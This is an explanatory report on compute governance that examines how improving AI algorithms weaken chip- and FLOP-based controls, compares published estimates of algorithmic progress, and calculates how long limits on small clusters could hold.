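# Algorithmic progress, compute governance and the case for monitoring AI research

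## What is compute governance, and why does it depend on algorithms?

Compute governance means using control over AI chips, or information about who holds them and what they run, to reach policy goals. "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI model. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. The approach appeals to regulators because the most capable AI systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that officials can find and count.

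The capability developers can get from a given number of chips depends on their algorithms, the methods they use to build and train a model. Better methods achieve the same result with less computing, so a rule that limits chips or computing becomes weaker as methods improve. Some researchers conclude that governments need to monitor AI research as well as hardware, or even restrict some of that research. Others object on practical, legal and civil-liberties grounds.

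### What goes into an AI model

AI developers need three technical inputs: compute, data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), which makes the case for compute governance, compares data to fuel and compute to the engine. Algorithms are the code that sets a model's structure and the procedure by which it learns. Skilled people have to produce and combine all three. The inputs can advance separately. For example, the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, was a new algorithm that researchers invented in 2017 with about as much data and compute as earlier teams had.

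Engineers measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that developers get about 30 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than 10,000 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Developers finish in months because they run tens of thousands of chips in parallel.

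AI uses compute for both training and inference. During training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, for example when someone asks a chatbot a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but models give many answers, and Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that inference took the majority of all AI compute.

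Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Most compute governance proposals therefore target training, where the hardware is hardest to hide. The distinction between training and running a model has blurred somewhat since developers began to build "reasoning" systems, which work through a problem at length before answering. These systems perform better with more compute at the time of use, which rules about training compute do not cover.

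Developers spend so much on training because more spending has produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. Skill at any particular task is less predictable and can jump suddenly. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 350 million in thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. The compute a dollar buys doubled only every two years or slightly longer, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

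### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute a practical target for policy.

Large computing clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a large power connection. In 2023, only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the largest size class, above 100 megawatts. However, an owner could put chips underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what the chips are doing.

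Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two users cannot use the same processing time at once. Compute is quantifiable too, because inspectors can count chips and each chip has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre chip designs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A government with influence over any of these firms can affect the global supply.

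The same report grades each input as high, medium or low on these four properties. The grades are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they show the basis of the case for governing compute. Compute is the only input graded high on any property, and it is graded high on all four. Skilled people get a medium grade on every property except quantifiability, where they get a low one. Data gets a medium grade for excludability and quantifiability and a low grade for the other two. Algorithms are the only input graded low on both detectability and excludability, the two properties that matter most for denying others access to something.

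Algorithms are hard to control because they are information. Once a paper is online, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Even unpublished methods are hard to control. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insight" for a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are held in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some are compact enough for one person to memorise, and experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. A rival may also discover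 the same insight independently, which secrecy cannot prevent.

Some algorithmic knowledge is too detailed to memorize, such as a complete training system, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A stolen method is also of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so controlling compute limits what people can do with ideas that have already spread.

### The main instruments

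Policymakers have four main ways of acting on compute.

- Reporting thresholds oblige developers to notify a regulator, or to take on further duties, when a training run passes a stated number of FLOP; the EU's AI Act draws its line at 10^25.
- Chip export controls forbid the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to particular countries, as the United States did with China in October 2022.
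- Monitoring of data centres uses billing records, power consumption or inspections to learn who is using large amounts of compute and for what kind of work.
- Caps on training, which remain proposals, would prohibit any run above a stated amount of compute.

These measures differ greatly in how ready they are. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that export controls and reporting rules are workable today, whereas chips that securely count their own operations still need years of development. Existing reporting regimes rely on figures that developers supply, with no independent technical check. A strict cap would require extensive monitoring. In Barnett's version, states would ban training above the threshold, move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and let other states verify all of it.

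Thresholds and caps use an amount of physical compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and export controls rely more loosely on the same link. Some critics reject this proxy outright. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) traces how the sound observation that compute is a practical bottleneck for frontier research turned into the much more doubtful claim that compute indicates how easily someone could turn a system into a weapon. Even if compute is a rough indicator of capability, the level of capability that a given amount indicates changes over time.

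### Effective compute

Researchers describe that change with a quantity called effective compute. Let C be the physical compute of a training run, in FLOP. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, measured against a reference method for which A = 1. Then effective compute is

E = A × C

E is the amount of compute that the reference method would have needed to get the same result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compare the compute it took to train the models of 2018 with the compute it would have taken to scale up the methods of 2012 until they performed as well. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use the same measure in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, where one algorithm is twice as good as another if it reaches the same score with half the compute.

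Ho and colleagues also show how A arises. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D compute, where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. A better method makes the model perform as though N or D were larger than it is. If new techniques have the same effect as using 1.5 times as many weights and twice as much data, then A = 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the developer has in effect tripled the compute without adding chips.

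Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP and A triples every year, which is close to what Ho and colleagues estimate for 2012 to 2023. If A is 1 when the cap takes effect, the largest lawful run has an effective compute, E, of 10^25 FLOP. Because A keeps growing while the cap holds C fixed, E for the largest lawful run rises to 3 × 10^25 after one year and 2.7 × 10^26 after three. Developers can then lawfully train a model that would have required 27 times the legal limit with the methods available when the cap took effect.

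To keep effective compute at its original level, the government would have to lower the cap each year, reaching about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by the third year. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a training run at that reduced cap would occupy about 40 H100s for a year, compared with about 1,070 at the original cap, and would therefore be much harder to detect.

Hardware progress does not change how much computation a limit in FLOP allows, but it increases how much a limit on the number of chips or on spending allows. Hardware and algorithmic progress both affect inspectors, because developers need less hardware each year to reach a given capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must therefore either cover a large amount of compute from the start or expand over time.

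The formula is a simplification. Epoch AI, a research group that built an economic model around effective compute, acknowledges in *GATE* (2025) that the model reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and ignores the possibility that a technique helps more at some scales than at others. Ho and colleagues count only improvements to the first and largest stage of training, not the later refinements, which use less compute. A multiplier on compute is also a poor description of advances that give models new abilities. Still, the basic effect is easy to find in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

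### A weakness its proponents acknowledged

Advocates of compute governance anticipated this. Sastry and colleagues put algorithmic and hardware progress first in their list of threats to its effectiveness. They wrote that each year developers can reach a given level of performance with less, cheaper and more widely distributed compute, which makes compute "somewhat less governable". They added that close scrutiny of large training runs could encourage developers to look for more efficient methods, although the commercial incentive is already very strong. They also pointed to specialised models that had never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

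They replied that much depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters. The compute needed to match last year's best model falls, but the compute needed to build this year's best keeps rising for as long as larger runs bring better results. A few very large developers will then continue to lead, and governments can regulate them through their chips. This is a reasonable answer if the gravest risks come from whichever models are most advanced. It helps much less if a fixed level of capability is dangerous whoever has it, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling.

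People disagree about whether compute controls are enough, whether they only gain time, and whether governments must monitor research too. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls and similar tools delay the spread of a dangerous capability for a limited period, which governments should use to build defences. Barnett goes further, arguing that if progress continues unchecked until a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model, compute-based governance probably becomes infeasible, and governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

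## How fast are algorithms improving, and why do estimates differ?

Published estimates range from about twofold to as much as 60-fold a year. The threefold rate in the earlier example of a training cap is near the bottom of that range. The estimates differ partly because of ordinary uncertainty, as developers seldom disclose how much compute a model took or how they trained it. Researchers also measure different things, including how well models predict text, how they score on tests, and what they cost to use. Estimates also depend on the size of the training run, because some of the most important methods save far more compute on large runs than on small ones.

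### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. Suppose training a model to a loss of 3.0 takes 10^21 FLOP with the old method and 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP with the new one, where loss is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. The new method's gain is 10^21 / (2.5 × 10^20) = 4. The A in the formula for effective compute is this gain measured against a fixed reference method.

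A gain of 4 at one run size may not hold at another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs compute C / f(C) to do as well as the old method does with C. In the example, f(10^21) = 4, but f(10^18) might be 2 and f(10^24) might be 15. Sometimes f is undefined, because the old method stops improving and could not match the new one with any amount of compute.

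Scaling laws show when the gain will grow. As compute rises, loss falls towards a floor, and the part of the loss above the floor shrinks roughly as a power of compute. Write that part as a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two equal at C and C / f(C), and solving for f, gives

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, f is constant and the method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If β is larger, the proportion saved grows with the size of the run, so no single number describes the benefit. With α = 0.075 and β = 0.1, for example, f grows as C^0.25, so it rises tenfold each time compute rises 10,000-fold.

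### Estimates from past models

The first estimates came from comparing old models with newer ones. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image-recognition system, than its creators had used. This means efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year.

For language models, the standard historical figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They gathered more than 200 published results for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which loss depends on model size, the amount of training data and the year of publication. They used the year as a proxy for better methods, because it accounts for improvement that size and data do not explain. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction a year (2^(12/8)). Their 95 per cent interval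 for the halving time was five to 14 months, which is equivalent to a reduction of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year.

Developers adopted better methods in the same years in which they bought more chips, so it is difficult for this approach to separate the effects of the two statistically. More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 note by Parker Whitfill, who argued that correcting for this overlap could make the estimate of total algorithmic progress ten times smaller. The data also stop in 2023, before developers began to release reasoning models, and leave out the later stages of training.

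### Estimates from benchmark scores

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, come closer to measuring what people want from a model. But models soon reach the top score, so few benchmarks can compare models released several years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. They assigned each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. They chose the numbers that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

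To get from capability to algorithmic progress, they assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Estimating k requires models that differ only in compute. Three families of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with four models in each, came close to this and gave an average k of 0.168. Among models that were the most capable when released, b rose by 0.297 a year. So the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

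A second estimate used the models with the highest b at each date, meaning the most efficient ones, whether or not they were the most capable. Its central figure was about ninefold a year.

The uncertainty is very large, with the first estimate ranging from onefold (no progress) to 50-fold and the second from threefold to 40-fold. Most of it comes from k, which appears inside an exponential. With Δb kept at 0.297, a k of 0.20 would give about fourfold a year and a k of 0.12 about twelvefold. A lower k implies that compute helps less, so the calculation attributes more of the observed improvement to algorithms. The Llama 2 models alone give a central estimate of fourfold on both measures, while the Llama 3.1 models give 20-fold and 30-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. They were more suspicious of its figures but had no strong reason to drop them.

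They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. A distilled model's final training run can be small because another developer or team has already used the compute to train the stronger model. They also assumed that k is constant over time and across scales, because they had too little data to test this.

### Which methods produced the gains

Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of particular innovations more directly through ablation, which means removing one component at a time. They started from a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped a single component for its older equivalent, and measured how much more training compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

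Most of the savings were small. SwiGLU, a newer version of the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input, saved a factor of 1.17. A newer way of representing each word's position in the text saved a factor of 1.44. Changes to the schedule that controls how fast the model learns saved less than 5 per cent. The larger gains came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in range, which saved a factor of 1.87, and from Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting the weights, which saved about as much. Papers that introduced an innovation tended to report bigger gains than later papers that tested it alongside others.

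Multiplying the individual savings from four of these changes gives an expected gain of 3.43, but a transformer with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing one component from a modern model can therefore exaggerate how much that component contributed.

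They then compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before 2017. At this small scale, moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer produced only a 6.28-fold gain. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, including better data, raised the total to about 60-fold. They interpreted the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues as estimating a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

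Scale explains most of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million weights, and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. The LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4, which takes a larger run. A transformer built with older components improved with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one. The small refinements therefore saved a roughly constant proportion of compute, whereas the switch from LSTMs to transformers saved a larger proportion as runs grew.

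Another scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers split compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published scaling laws that recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two rules perform about equally well in the range Kaplan's team had tested, but that beyond it the older rule wastes more and more compute as runs grow. The gain from switching rules stays below tenfold up to about 10^24 FLOP.

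To estimate the total gain for real models, they extended these curves to the compute that notable models used in each year. At the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the switch to the transformer contributed a 725-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Together, these give a gain of about 6,930-fold since 2012, or 2.2-fold a year. At the 2025 level of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the total reached 21,400-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, made up 91 per cent of it in logarithmic terms. A revision of the paper lowered the 2023 total to 3,360-fold, with a range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold depending on the assumptions.

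A developer who kept training small models would have gained only about 20-fold from the same discoveries, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser chips, would bring over ten years. Much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from developers moving to larger runs, where two older discoveries bring larger gains. If so, limits on compute might also slow algorithmic progress.

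Mixture-of-experts models illustrate the same difficulty. They divide part of the network into many "experts" and use only a few for each piece of text, so they can have more weights without a proportional increase in computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published comparisons that the gain over an ordinary, or "dense", transformer is at most twofold. One study reported a threefold gain, but it did not compare the two designs at equal compute with each at its best setting.

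The estimated rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, the algorithmic advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, while the advantage over a dense transformer stays at twofold, a growth rate of zero. A high historical rate measured against an LSTM therefore does not guarantee that developers are finding ways to beat today's methods.

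The twofold figure may depend on scale. The revised paper notes that researchers have begun to find better ways of increasing the number of experts, and that these might save more compute on larger runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the possibility with invented numbers, a gain of 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25. Davidson guesses that AI companies check their progress every few months. The size of runs changes little in that time, so scale dependence would distort a company's own measurements much less than it distorts a comparison over a decade.

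The weak point in Gundlach and colleagues' work is how far they extrapolate. By the usual rule for training compute, their largest transformer took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. That is about a million times less than their 2025 figure, which is itself well below the largest runs of that year. Over that range, a small error in an exponent becomes a very large error in the result. Few researchers have studied how LSTMs behave at scale, and better settings might have narrowed the gap between them and transformers. Similarly, engineers long believed that a simpler training procedure was far worse than Adam for transformers, until others found settings that closed most of the difference. An earlier study of speech models also found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which gives that broad finding some independent support, but the thousandfold totals are much less secure.

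### Better data and better models

Most estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress, because it also reduces the compute needed for a given result. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of better data from that of other algorithmic improvements. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models by pairing recipes with text from different years. The training text varied, so they could not compare the models by loss and used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead.

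At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain over the six years and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. The early collection held about nine billion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections drew on the whole web, and their makers trained separate programs to pick out the text that would help a model most. The two gains were largely independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year.

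This is another result from small models, and Patel and Han doubt that it carries over directly to large ones. A small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality text, whereas a large model can absorb more of it without much harm. They also think that compute savings understate the value of work on model design. Large training runs are prone to break down, for instance when the corrections to the weights become so large that learning fails, and many design changes made it possible for developers to use more compute. Compute-equivalent gain measures savings on a run that both methods can complete, so it largely misses advances that make bigger runs possible.

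### Falling prices

The fastest steady trend is in price. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Costs can fall much faster in individual cases. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

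These are costs of running a model, which can move in a different direction from the cost of training one. Patel and Han note that developers train some leading models on up to 100 times more data than the Chinchilla rule suggests for their size. This wastes training compute but yields a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Reasoning models, by contrast, need less training compute for the same performance but cost much more to run. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimated in 2025 that the shift to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in training compute.

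Prices also fall for reasons outside the algorithm, such as faster chips, better software for serving many users, and competition between sellers. Distillation lowers them too, by transferring some of a large model's skill to a small one. Prices can therefore fall 13-fold while the compute needed for training falls much more slowly.

### Pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI released a new kind of evidence in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presented the company's own record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported this as perplexity, another way of expressing loss. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and its loss is the logarithm of that number. He argues that skill at prediction underlies AI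 models' other abilities, and proposes perplexity as a common measure for developers.

The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year at first and then by about 14 per cent a year.

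Loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when algorithms improve, so the compute-equivalent gain cannot be worked out from the curve alone. A sevenfold change in the slope therefore does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research to several larger runs in quick succession. If so, part of the steepness comes from clearing a backlog, and the line would flatten once OpenAI had caught up. The account relies on public remarks and informed guesses about OpenAI's schedule, and gw does not claim to be certain of it.

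There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the score, and that the company admits its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

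Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, most importantly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability scale and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, the gap between the two models equals more than a year of progress by the most capable models. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable.

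Broader measures place the acceleration elsewhere. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the leading models in their benchmark data improved 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none, so this result needs support from other evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some, finding that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

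Capability indices do not show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss data in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that the gap arises because models differ in how well they turn extra output, such as long reasoning, into better results. Data from other companies may help to settle the question. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the day before, includes Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not reflect reinforcement learning.

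### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

The estimates line up better once it is clear what each one measures.

| Source | Rate | Measure | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold a year | Training compute to match one image-recognition system | 2012–2019 | Covers a single task |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold a year | Training compute to reach a fixed loss | 2012–2023 | Methods and compute improved together, so their effects are hard to separate |
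| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2-fold a year, about 2.1-fold after revision | Training compute an LSTM would need to match newer methods | 2012–2023 | Extrapolates from very small models |
| Patel and Han | Just under 2-fold a year | Training compute to reach a score on easy benchmarks, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | Small models and public methods only |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold a year (1 to 50) for the most capable models; 9-fold (3 to 40) for the most efficient | Training compute to reach a capability score | Models up to 2025 | Depends heavily on three families of Llama models |
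| Epoch AI | 13-fold a year | Price of reaching a benchmark score | Up to 2026 | Includes cheaper chips, competition and distillation |
| Cotra and Denain | Loss falling 7.1 times as fast as before | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | 2022–2026 | One company, and no separation of compute from algorithms |

Estimates based on loss or controlled experiments cluster around two- to threefold a year, and those based on benchmarks are higher. One likely reason is that benchmark scores reflect improvements in later stages of training, which loss does not measure. Another is that the benchmark studies cover more recent years. There is not yet enough evidence to tell how much of the difference is a real acceleration.

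Frontier progress also differs from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the extra capability that new methods give to the developers with the largest training runs. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is possible, can copy published methods and data, and can distil the leader's model. But followers with little compute gain less from methods whose benefits grow with scale, which should slow catch-up at the low end of the compute range.

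The highest estimate is for catch-up. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in December 2025 that it might be as fast as 60-fold a year. This is far above the rates from controlled experiments, but not much above the top of the ranges that Ho, Denain and colleagues report.

The assumed rate of improvement makes a large difference to how much compute a developer would need even two years from now. A capability that requires 10^25 FLOP today takes nearly 13,000 H100s running for a month, at the chip speed assumed earlier. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer could reach the same capability in two years' time with about 1,400 H100s running for a month. The developer would need about 160 at ninefold a year and about four at 60-fold.

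## Does cheaper capability defeat compute controls, or only limit how long they work?

Cheaper training helps everyone who builds AI models, including the developers who already spend the most. A small group can eventually train a model that once only a large company could afford, but by then the large company can train a better one. Whether falling costs defeat compute controls therefore depends on what the controls are for. Controls meant to keep a particular capability out of most people's hands will work only for a limited time, but those meant to keep some developers or countries ahead of others can keep working as costs fall.

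### The access effect and the performance effect

The standard model of this process comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, a developer's budget buys an amount of compute that depends on the price and speed of chips, and the developer's algorithms turn that compute into performance. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given budget, so it rises when either chips or algorithms improve. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, for example, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

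As efficiency rises, more people can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and every budget, including the largest, buys more performance than before (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues consider three kinds of developer. Large compute investors try to build the most capable models. Secondary actors, such as smaller AI companies, spend heavily without aiming for the lead. Compute-limited actors include academics and individuals. The paper's curves have no numbers on them, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the three train with 10^26, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP, none of them ever uses more, and the compute needed for any capability falls threefold a year. If a new capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, only the large investor can reach it. The secondary actor can reach it after 2.1 years and the compute-limited actor after 6.3 years. By then, the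 large investor's 10^26 FLOP achieves what would take 10^29 FLOP with today's methods, and it still has a thousand times the effective compute of the compute-limited actor.

Dangerous capabilities spread in the same way, even if the first developer never lets anyone else use its model, because others can eventually train their own. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before many others can reproduce a capability a "critical period". Officials have only a few developers to watch during that period, but they may lose part of it because developers can miss a dangerous capability in testing and discover it only when the model is already in wide use.

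The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has equal access to new methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage, because the largest developers have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret. The scale-dependent improvements that Gundlach and colleagues identified also favour the leaders. However, followers can use models they didn't train. When a leader publishes a model's weights, everyone with enough chips to run it gets the capability immediately.

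A lead also loses its value where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost no accuracy and small developers have caught up. In direct competition, however, even a narrow lead can be worth a great deal. A trading firm whose model is slightly faster than its rivals' may take most of the profit.

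### Absolute capability or relative lead

Some proponents of compute governance think a lasting lead is enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building compliance checks into AI chips, argues that whoever has the most compute will very probably stay ahead, so an international agreement needs to cover only "the ever-moving frontier" and need not maintain a fixed limit on capability indefinitely.

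Keeping a lead in capability works against dangers that depend on whose model is better. A country worried about a rival's military AI cares mainly about whether its own is better, and a company defending its network can benefit from having a stronger model than the attacker. A lead does not work against a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, a much better model in a government laboratory does not make it harmless.

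Barnett takes the absolute view and sets the dangerous level fairly low. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could substantially speed up AI research, or if someone could modify it to do so. He also argues that a mistake would be nearly irreversible, because once a developer has trained such a model, other states may be unable to confirm that every copy is gone, even if the developer has deleted them all.

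Pilz and colleagues, who explain why leaders stay ahead, accept part of both positions. They favour oversight of the largest computing clusters because new dangers will probably appear there first. But they also say that oversight and defensive measures may be inadequate, despite the leaders' advantage, if a model lets individuals cause great harm or if models above some level of performance are inherently uncontrollable. In those cases, they suggest, governments may need ways to stop development, including moratoria on specific areas of research.

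### How long an absolute limit could last

Sixteen H100s make a useful test case, because one proposed treaty would allow clusters of that size to operate outside monitored data centres. If the owner achieves 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, somewhat more than the 30 per cent assumed earlier, sixteen of them running for a year perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today needs about 500 times as much compute as the cluster can supply. If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, the cluster will be able to supply enough after log(500) / log(g) years.

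The answer depends on which estimate of g is right. The central estimates are threefold a year, from past language models, and ninefold, from benchmark scores. The fastest, 60-fold, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. The slowest, about 1.9-fold, comes from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to calculate that algorithms improved 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

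| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s | 4 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.2 years | 9.7 years | 11.8 years |
| 3-fold | 1.9 years | 5.7 years | 6.9 years |
| 9-fold | 0.9 years | 2.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |

The rate of progress matters much more than the size of the permitted cluster. Lowering the limit from 16 chips to four would gain about 15 months if progress is threefold a year, but only four months if it is 60-fold. A group with 1,000 chips, which a medium-sized company could easily afford, would need less than two years at any of the three faster rates.

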